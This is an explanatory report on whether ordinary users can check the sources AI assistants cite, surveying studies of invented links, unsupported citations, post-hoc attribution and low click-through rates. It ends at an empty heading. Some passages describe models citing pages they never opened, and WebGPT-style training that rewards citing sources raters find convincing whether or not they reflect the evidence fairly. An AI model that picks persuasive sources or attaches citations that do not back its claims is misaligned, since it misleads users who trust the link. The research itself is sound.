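# Can ordinary users verify the sources an AI assistant cites?

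## What checking an AI assistant's citation involves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often cite web pages, news articles or papers for their claims, either by link or by reference. The language models behind these assistants can produce fluent statements that are false. People who build and study the assistants often defend citations as a safeguard because a reader who doubts a claim can look it up.

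How well citations work as a safeguard depends on who checks them. A reference librarian with a free afternoon can check almost any citation. But most people who use AI assistants are ordinary users, meaning they have neither expertise in the question they asked nor professional training in checking sources, and they are usually in a hurry.

AI assistants differ in how they display references and how many they give. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, catalogued how nine assistants displayed their references in July 2025. All nine put references inside the text, six also used a sidebar, and five used a footer. All nine let users click through to the source, and seven showed a preview when the cursor rested on the marker. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, and DeepSeek gave 2.1.

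### How an assistant comes to cite something

An AI assistant may link to a page that it didn't use when writing the sentence, though readers naturally assume that it did. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) sorts the citation methods in 134 research papers. A model can recall a reference from its training, retrieve pages and write from them, or write the answer and then look for pages that fit it. Among methods that use outside documents, 58% retrieve first and 18% write first. Most of the rest work from documents that the user supplies.

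Recalling sources from training is the crudest way for an assistant to cite them, and when it fails, the assistant typically cites something that does not exist. The model has learned what titles and author lists look like and can generate new ones. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that early versions of ChatGPT did this often, but they consider such fake references relatively easy to spot. The link is dead, or a search for the title finds nothing.

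When an assistant writes first and adds links afterwards, the linked pages are real, but the text wasn't based on them. The search looks for pages that resemble the claim, so a false claim can easily be linked to a page that covers the same subject in many of the same words. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with citing during the writing, mostly using one small model. On a set of fact-verification questions, citing during the writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied only 27% of the citations that a full answer needed. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of those needed. With either method, giving the model retrieved documents helped most.

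Searching for sources before answering comes closest to what readers assume an assistant does, but it can still go wrong in at least two ways. In one, the assistant never opens the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, on facts that had changed after its training ended. In 53.6% of the episodes where it searched, it answered only from the short extracts on the results page. In August 2026 they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, got 18 results and opened none. It answered yes and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had held the job since March.

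The other is that the assistant has the right page but cites a different one. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave small open models five passages per question. In one case a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. Copying words this way moved about one citation in seven on two of the three Wikipedia-based question sets, and one in eleven on the third. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of another small model. They found that its decision to add a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in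 the question and the document, and was partly separate from the process that produced the answer. Nobody has shown that the largest commercial assistants behave in exactly this way, but there is no obvious reason to assume they don't.

If the cited page backs the claim, the user has evidence for it, wherever the model got it. But the way an assistant picks pages affects how far a user can trust a link without opening it. An assistant that matches names and phrases will usually find a page on the right subject, so the title gives little warning that the page may not support the claim.

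### The check as a chain

In an invented example, a homeowner with a draughty old house asks an assistant whether a heat pump would save her money. Its answer includes the sentence "Heat pumps cut heating bills by 40% in older houses", with a small numbered link. The link leads to a long article on the website of a firm that installs heat pumps. Two-thirds of the way down, the firm writes, "Customers who insulated their older homes first cut their bills by up to 40%." The assistant has left out the insulation and presented a maximum as a typical result. To catch these errors through the citation, the homeowner has to complete six steps.

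1. She notices the citation. She is reading for the answer, and the marker is a grey numeral at the end of a line.
2. She opens it, which means leaving an answer that already seems complete.
3. She finds the passage. The article runs to 3,000 words, and the link leads to the top of the page.
4. She compares the passage with the claim. The figure of 40% is in both, and someone who is only looking for the number will stop there. She has to see that "insulated first" and "up to" are missing from the answer.
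5. She judges the source. The firm sells heat pumps, and the 40% comes from its own customers, so even the more careful sentence deserves some discount.
6. She changes her mind. If she had already half decided to buy, she may see the mismatch and shrug it off.

The chance that she catches the error is the product of the chances at each step:

P(caught) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the chance that she notices the citation, p₂ is the chance that she opens it given that she noticed it, and each later term is likewise conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Multiplying these terms follows the chain rule of probability, which does not require the steps to be independent. Six steps at 90% each give a total of 53%. If the chance of opening falls to 10% and the other five stay at 90%, the total drops to about 6%. Perfecting the comparison step would then raise the total only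 to 6.6%, while doubling the rate of opening would double it. However skilled the user is at the other steps, the total cannot exceed the 10% chance of opening the citation.

People who open links unprompted are probably more careful than people who don't. A design that persuades everyone to click may bring in readers who skim, and the chance of a correct comparison among those who open the link will then fall. For the same reason, multiplying a click rate from one study by a detection rate from another gives only a rough estimate of how often users detect errors overall.

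Longer answers make a bad citation harder to find. If one of an answer's ten citations is bad, a user who opens one link at random has a one in ten chance of opening the bad one.

When a user compares a claim with its source, a matching number can be falsely reassuring, because it may refer to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents back to the agents' own result files. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A test that checked only whether the number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. A hurried reader who just searches a web page for "40%" is applying the same test, although web pages differ from result files.

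### Does it exist, does it support the claim, is it reliable?

Users tend to run together three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is reliable. A working link shows only that the source exists. The heat pump article exists, but it does not support the sentence as written and comes from an interested party. The PayPal article also existed, and it came from the company itself, which most people would count as a good sign, but it was too old.

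Checking one aspect of a citation reveals little about the others. A user who has confirmed that a page is respectable, for example, still knows very little about whether the assistant reported it correctly. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten models, all to pages they could retrieve. They checked whether the answer reflected the page faithfully, whether that type of source suited the subject, and whether the page's purpose fitted the user's question. They found that 0.42% of citations failed all three checks, the same share as would be expected if the three kinds of failure were unrelated. A language model did the scoring, though its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on samples.

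The usual definition of "support" comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A source supports a claim if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to [source], [claim]." Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. A paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968 supports the claim without stating his age, because a hearer can do the subtraction. The claim has to make sense on its own before anyone applies the test, so "he was 25" must first become the full sentence about Harrison and the album.

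Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject a statement that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. The heat pump sentence fails by that standard. The test deliberately ignores the quality of the source and the truth of the claim, so a false claim can pass if an unreliable website supports it. The judgment is not always easy. The researchers trained nine full-time annotators, gave them feedback on pilot rounds, and had five people judge each example.

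With support defined, one can score a whole answer. The two standard measures come from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the claim they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of its claims that are fully supported by the citations attached to them. Suppose the homeowner's answer makes four claims:

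| Claim | Citations attached | Citations that support it | Claim fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps run on electricity | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| They cut bills by 40% in older houses | 1 | 0 | No |
| They need space outdoors | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Most last 20 years | 0 | 0 | No |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Two of the four claims have full support, so recall is 50%. If two sources each cover a different half of a sentence, Liu and colleagues count both as supporting it. An assistant could raise recall by citing every page on the internet for every sentence, but precision would fall sharply.

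Low precision means that some links will fail the check, so a careful reader can catch them. Low recall means that some claims lack adequate evidence, and where a claim has no link at all, as with the 20-year lifespan, the user would have to search for a source herself.

### Citations began as help for paid raters

Developers improve language models partly by having people rate their answers, but raters often cannot tell which of two confident explanations is accurate. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's attempt to get around this by having a model cite sources, so that non-experts could oversee it. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3, then the company's main language model, to search the web, follow links and collect passages as references for its answers. Raters then judged whether trustworthy references supported the claims, without having to research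 the question themselves. The researchers also pointed out that end users could follow up the sources, which is more or less the modern case for citations.

The raters had advantages that ordinary users lack. They usually had at least an undergraduate degree, had passed a paid trial and worked from detailed instructions. They took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers, and still agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues called references "far from a panacea", because the training rewarded a model for picking sources that raters would find convincing, whether or not those sources reflected the evidence fairly. They also worried that citations made answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much.

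DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to reduce the work of finding the relevant passage in a source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that gave a short quotation with each answer. The software could force the quotation to match the source word for word, so a rater could judge the claim without searching the page. Raters found the answer both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

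An answer from GopherCite could be supported by its quotation and still be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% both true and informative. Menick and colleagues also noted that the search results could include unreliable sources, and that a quotation could be accurate but cherry-picked, such as a line from one study when several others had failed to replicate it. They added that some claims can't be supported by a short quotation. Supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher", for example, would require going through the occupations of every president. A verified quotation nearly removes the step of finding the passage, but the reader still has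 to judge the source, and the model chooses which part of it the reader sees.

### What would count as workable

OpenAI paid its raters by the hour, but ordinary users check citations in their own time and have other things to do. Checking is workable for them only if it catches errors in the time they are willing to spend.

Suppose that one citation in twenty contains an error that the source would reveal, that a user who checks has an even chance of catching it, and that each check takes two minutes. (These figures are invented for illustration.) On average, she will make 40 checks, taking 80 minutes, for every error she catches. If the assistant improves until only one citation in a hundred contains such an error, catching one will take 200 checks and nearly seven hours. Better assistants therefore make checking less worthwhile for the individual, even though the remaining errors do as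 much harm as before when someone acts on them.

How much effort a check is worth also depends on how much the answer matters. A homeowner about to spend thousands on a heat pump can easily spare two minutes to check a source, provided she knows which of the ten links to open. Someone settling an argument over dinner may not bother to open even one.

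## How often the cited sources fail to support the answer

Some citation failures are much easier to spot than others. A user who clicks an invented reference or a dead link gets an error page immediately. If the page loads but covers a different subject, she can usually tell from the headline. If it covers the right subject but doesn't support the claim, she has to find the relevant passage and read it closely, as with the heat pump article. An unreliable page that supports the claim is even harder to spot, because it may look normal.

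Researchers have measured all five kinds of failure. Their figures vary enormously, partly because the assistants differ and partly because the researchers count differently.

### Invented references and dead links

Models still seem to invent some references when they work from memory. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 references on each of 1,000 research papers, without letting it search, and then looked for each reference in four bibliographic databases. With the model set to low reasoning effort, they confirmed 78% of the references and found no acceptable match for 12%. At high effort, they confirmed 85% and found no match for 7%. The rest matched partially. Some unmatched references may be real, because the databases have gaps and a garbled title can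 prevent a match.

Most assistants now search the web, so whether their links work matters more to users. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems. When a link failed to load, they checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links failed to load, and 3–13% counted as invented.

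Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, and 13.3% of them counted as invented. OpenAI's gave 41 per question, of which 3.5% counted as invented and another 6.6% no longer worked. For the eight ordinary search assistants, an average of 4.8% of links counted as invented. In a separate test of three models on questions from 32 fields, the share of links that failed to load ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 17% in healthcare and medicine.

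Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but their method can also overcount, because it treats a real page as invented if the page disappeared before the archive saved it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted links in much the same way, using conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Among links taken from the assistants' own search results, they classed 2.0% of ChatGPT's as invented, 1.7% of DeepSeek's, 1.1% of Claude's and 0.3% of Grok's. A search engine seldom returns a page that never existed, so many of these were probably real pages that vanished before they were archived. The true rate of invented links in everyday use may therefore be below 2%. Vanished pages are less likely to explain the 13.3% for Google's agent.

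The search tools had more trouble with news. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight of them in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools still invented some links and cited reposted copies instead of the originals. They were also bad at declining to answer when they could not find the article, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

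In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. These problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the figure combines failures that a reader can see at once with failures that take work to find.

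### Working links to pages that do not back the claim

In the broadest test of whether cited pages support the claims, *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports with citations, using a pool of 130 research questions. Software then split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their citations and fetched the cited pages. The researchers checked whether each link worked and used a language model to judge whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

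| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page backs the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
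| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, links worked more than 94% of the time. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the cited page was relevant in 81–96% of cases but backed the claim in only 39–77%. For the three open models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B), it backed the claim in as few as 24% of cases. Every GPT-5.4 link in the table's sample worked and nearly every page was on topic, but about half of the on-topic pages failed to back the claim. Some newer versions did worse than older ones, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 23 points below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 scoring 11 points below GPT-5.2.

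Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do by capping their tool calls (actions such as running a search). With 2 calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. The figure was 46% with 10 calls, about 40% with 30 to 100, and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80% with 2 calls to 58% with 150. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source.

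*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that explanation. It examined the components of three open deep research systems, in which several models divide the work of searching, summarising and writing. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sentences sampled, compared with 62% for one that summarised all the documents from a search together.

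### How much the method matters

Several of Onweller and colleagues' choices affect their figures, and most of them make the models look worse.

When a passage ended with a citation, their software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. People often cite this way, but a model may write three sentences of general background and then cite a source only for the fourth. The software would then check all four sentences against that source, which is likely to support only the last. The software also judged each citation separately, so two pages that each support half of a sentence can both fail, which Liu and colleagues' rule prevents.

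The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it or did not mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. Failing a claim that the page never mentions is fair, but failing every uncertain case lowers the scores further. For the relevance test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support test, but if they used one, the judge would have missed anything further down the page, including the crucial sentence in the heat pump article.

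The judge's mistakes could push the figures either way. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50–100 of its verdicts by hand, which is few for a comparison of 14 models, and they do not report how often it agreed with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested eight AI judges on 624 citations that a person had reviewed. The researchers planted errors in the text, such as the claim that a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is a finite sum, with a link to a textbook that describes it as infinite. On the test of support, the judges' F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of good citations that a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. Judges with similar scores still differed in how strict they were, so another judge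 could have moved all of Onweller and colleagues' percentages up or down.

The samples also look smaller than the headline number of 130 questions. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one in thirty, such as 16.7% or 83.3%, which fits 30 questions per model but not 130. The paper gives no citation counts for the experiment on search depth, and a score like 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations. GPT-5.4's results are also somewhat inconsistent. It scored 48% in the main comparison, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but only 17–37% in the depth experiment, with limits of 70 to 150 calls. The 17% figure is shaky, but the decline with depth is probably real, since it appears in both models and most of it occurs early.

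All of the researchers work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy, and the paper presents their own system for checking citations, so they had some reason to stress how many problems such a system would find. They also published the details that make this criticism possible.

A claim can be true even when its citation fails to support it. Hirsch and colleagues distinguished unsupported statements from faulty citations in Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the systems they studied. They traced 85% of the errors in its final reports to the component that assembles the text. Only about 31% of that component's errors were statements with no basis in the material it worked from. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the citation was missing, incomplete or dependent on notes that had no citation. For a user trying to verify the claim, the result is much the same, because she can't confirm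 it from the citation.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Two audits of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results, show how much the failure rate depends on the questions asked and how failures are counted.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined 98,020 claims from Overviews collected for trending searches in March and April 2026. An AI judge found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them. About 4% of all claims contradicted a cited page or had conflicting evidence, and the other 7% did not appear in the cited pages. For example, one Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its sources explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

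Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and used software to check the citations in its AI Overviews. The software found support for 47% of the statements that had a citation it could check. It was stricter than human coders, who disagreed with it on 19 of a sample of 100 statements and, in 16 of those cases, saw support where it had found none. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 57% of the statements had support, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Another fifth of everything in the Overviews consisted of factual statements with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

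Part of the gap between 11% and 43% comes from the questions. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches concerned sport, where the answer is often a score or a date, while the health questions were long and often complicated. The studies also judged support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the Overview supported it, and a typical Overview cited eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support for each statement in the pages cited for it.

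The stricter rule is closer to what an ordinary user experiences, because she clicks the link beside the sentence and will probably never see evidence that is on one of the other seven pages. In Amani and colleagues' collection of real conversations and their tests of newer models, the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported a substantial further share, and some claims matched only pages that the assistant had found but not cited. These are shares of all claims, including those with no link nearby, and the researchers checked their AI judges against people on only 30 examples. Even so, the pattern suggests that a user who opens only the nearest link will find no support for the claim much more than 11% of the time.

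### Pages that back the claim but deserve little trust

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of research on how websites get AI search tools to cite them, reports two results on the quality of cited pages. In one study, 71–86% of sources were rated credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another, detection software labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and AI-generated pages can be accurate, but checking one AI's claim against another AI's text gives a user little extra assurance that the claim is true.

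The two audits of AI Overviews differ on whether Google's summaries cite better sources than its ordinary results. Xu and colleagues used website credibility ratings from 0 to 1. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first page of results. But only 60% of the cited links had ratings, and the unrated ones were mostly social media and companies' own sites. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on points such as whether the text came from a qualified author or institution and whether the page disclosed its funding. The pages cited in Overviews did slightly worse than the top five search results on four of six measures. Commercial health sites appeared more often in Overviews, and hospitals and government services less often. Both findings could be true, because the audits covered different topics and compared different things.

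More worrying for users, Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than those with poorly supported ones. Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy by having an AI grader score each Overview against criteria that doctors had written for that question. Where the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews made such a claim. A user who confirmed that an Overview's sources supported it would therefore have learned very little about whether its medical advice was sound.

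### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, users could catch many bad references by looking them up. A study that year by William Walters and Esther Wilder, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely made up. Mobini and colleagues could not match 7–12% of the references from GPT-5.5, also working from memory, at all, though some of those may be real. With a search tool, the rate in everyday use is around 2% or less. Developers can reduce it further by using software to test whether links work before the user sees them.

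Invented references have become less common, but there is no sign of a similar fall in claims that the cited pages don't support. When Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023, human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The annotators still rated the answers' usefulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Three years later, the commercial models tested by Onweller and colleagues scored 39–77%, and the health Overviews scored about 57%. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, and the newer systems often attempt longer and harder answers.

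Evidence on models released since the summer of 2026 is thin, and nobody seems to have repeated the 14-model comparison with them. The closest study is *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It tested five AI tools on finding articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe, and compared their results with a list of 102 articles that researchers had compiled by hand. The tools missed many articles, but all 120 entries they named in total were genuine and on the human list.

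The researchers then gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked how each article used the term "Spanish plume". The tools recognised all 18 articles in which the Spanish plume was important, but they labelled the term's use as substantial in 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing. Two experts read the tools' written summaries of the literature and judged them largely accurate.

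An article that mentions the Spanish plume only once will turn up in a search for the phrase, and a user who opens it will find the words on the page. She would notice that the assistant had exaggerated the article's importance only if she read enough to see what it is about. The outdated PayPal article was a similar case. With most bad citations from current assistants, the link works and the page is on the right subject, so users can find the error only by reading the page and comparing it with the claim.

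## How often users open the cited sources

Estimates of how often people open the sources an assistant cites range from about 1% to over 40%. The low figures come from records of user behavior, and the high ones from self-reports in surveys.

### What browsing logs show

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. They recruited the panel to be as representative as possible, and its members made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. On pages with an Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without an Overview. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an Overview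 (26% against 16%).

The researchers inferred clicks from the next address each person visited. They reran every search in April to find out which links the page had offered, but some people had probably seen a different Overview, or none, in March. The researchers also counted only the first three sources in each Overview, although Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 88% of Overviews cited at least three. Both problems could hide real clicks. On the other hand, if a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, a click on either counted towards the Overview. The 1% also represents few clicks, probably around 160. According to the trade news site PPC Land, Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

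The data are observational, so the gap between 8% and 15% may partly reflect differences in the searches themselves. Google shows Overviews more often for questions, many of which can be answered in a few sentences. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the form of the search and individual habits, but an experiment provides stronger evidence. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension that hid Overviews from a random group. On searches that triggered an Overview, people made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search when they could see it and 0.61 when the extension hid it. The share of these searches that led to no outside click was 72% with the Overview visible and 54% with it hidden.

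In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that figure refers to searches with an Overview, users clicked a cited source about three times per 100 searches. That rate is higher than 1% but still very low.

### Logs from chatbots

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT users visited outside websites from it, using records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. The study divided each household's use of ChatGPT into sessions, starting a new one when more than an hour passed before someone reloaded the same conversation. Of the 409,133 sessions, 5.4% led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit from it to another site.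 The rate per message was even lower. In July 2025, a visit followed 1.3% of messages.

Many of these sessions never involved a web search, so there may have been no citation to click. A leaked OpenAI report described by the trade publication Search Engine Journal avoids this problem because it counts how often ChatGPT displayed particular links. The most successful page appeared in 185,000 conversations and drew 3,800 clicks, or 2%. ChatGPT often displayed the page more than once in a conversation, so only about 0.8% of its appearances led to a click. Most other pages did far worse. These figures are leaked and reported secondhand, but they fit the other logs reasonably well.

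A visit to an outside site isn't necessarily a check, either. About a quarter of the visits from ChatGPT that Shi and colleagues could classify went to a site's homepage, which is rarely the place to confirm a specific claim. Agarwal and Sen's experiment included a third group, who had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for all their searches. About 30% of their conversations led to an outside click, several times the rate for ChatGPT, but these included searches where they only wanted to reach a particular website. Many people in this group also dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

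People click on cited sources more often when they came to read articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers who used the newspaper's own search. Some readers saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. About 14% of their searches led directly to a click on a cited article. The researchers note that readers may click for more detail as well as to verify something.

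Even people doing research open few sources when an AI tool writes the answer. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, studied logs from Asta, an assistant for scientific literature. Users followed a link to a paper from at least 15% of the reports that listed papers, but from only about 4–5.5% of those that answered a question. The second figure understates how often users checked sources, because they could click a citation to see a supporting excerpt without leaving the report. Clicks on those excerpts became 27% more frequent between a user's first and fourth question, so some people seem to learn what citations are for.

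### What students did when asked to judge accuracy

Logs cannot show whether a user had any reason to doubt the answer. Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 undergraduates a reason by asking them to study answers from nine assistants and judge the answers' accuracy. The questions included why leaves change colour in autumn and whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change. The researchers didn't mention the references, so the students decided for themselves whether to use them.

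ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 across the assistants, and students often accepted an answer without looking at its references. This held even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated least accurate.

The 12% is ambiguous because the main text doesn't define the rates. It could mean that students clicked 12% of ChatGPT's references, or roughly one per answer, which would be fairly diligent. If it means they clicked a reference in 12% of the answers, they opened no sources in about seven out of eight. Twelve students are also too few to compare nine assistants reliably, and students who have to evaluate somebody else's question may care little about the answer. In other experiments, Ding and colleagues recorded a hover rate of 9.8%, and Kim and colleagues recorded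 a click rate of 26%.

### What people say they do

People report opening sources much more often in surveys than the logs show. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the share among those users is about 44%, or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding. The institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds better.

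Ipsos, a polling company, got lower but still substantial figures in a nationally representative UK survey. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The AOP, a publishers' association, released the survey and has an interest in low numbers, because its members lose traffic when readers stay inside an AI tool. Even so, the survey's figures are many times higher than those in the logs.

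The figures are even higher when researchers ask about verification in general. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a chatbot's answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do.

| Source | What it counts | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicks on one of the first three cited sources | Visits to Google pages with an AI Overview | About 1% |
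| Search Engine Journal | Clicks on the most successful page | ChatGPT conversations that displayed it | 2% |
| Haddad and colleagues | Clicks through to a paper | Asta reports answering a question | About 4–5.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Visits to any outside site | ChatGPT sessions, with or without citations | 5.4% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on ChatGPT's references | Not defined | About 12% |
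| Lee and colleagues | Clicks on a cited article | Washington Post searches with an AI answer | About 14% |
| Reeves | People who say they would click a media link | UK ChatGPT users | 26% |
| Reuters Institute | People who say they always or often click through | People who use chatbots for news | About 44% |

Much of the spread arises because the logs count occasions and the surveys count people. Someone who asks a hundred questions a week and opens one source has a rate of 1%, but she can truthfully say that she would click a link. She may also be thinking of the few answers she cared about. Survey answers of "always or often" are harder to reconcile with the logs, because three-quarters of the ChatGPT households made no recorded visit in ten months. The groups differ, since people who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news, but exaggeration probably explains part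 of the gap.

The logs also don't record checks made without opening the citation, such as typing a claim from ChatGPT into Google. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), the most common ways of checking an AI answer included looking for more information online, seeing what other internet users had written, and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

The chance of catching a bad citation depends on how often users open each link, which is lower than the rate per conversation. The logs also combine the first two steps of the check, noticing the citation and opening it. If users open a given link 2% of the time and each of the four later steps succeeds 90% of the time, they will catch about 1.3% of the errors. They would catch more if they tended to open the links behind doubtful claims, but most bad citations give them little reason for doubt.

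### Why people don't click

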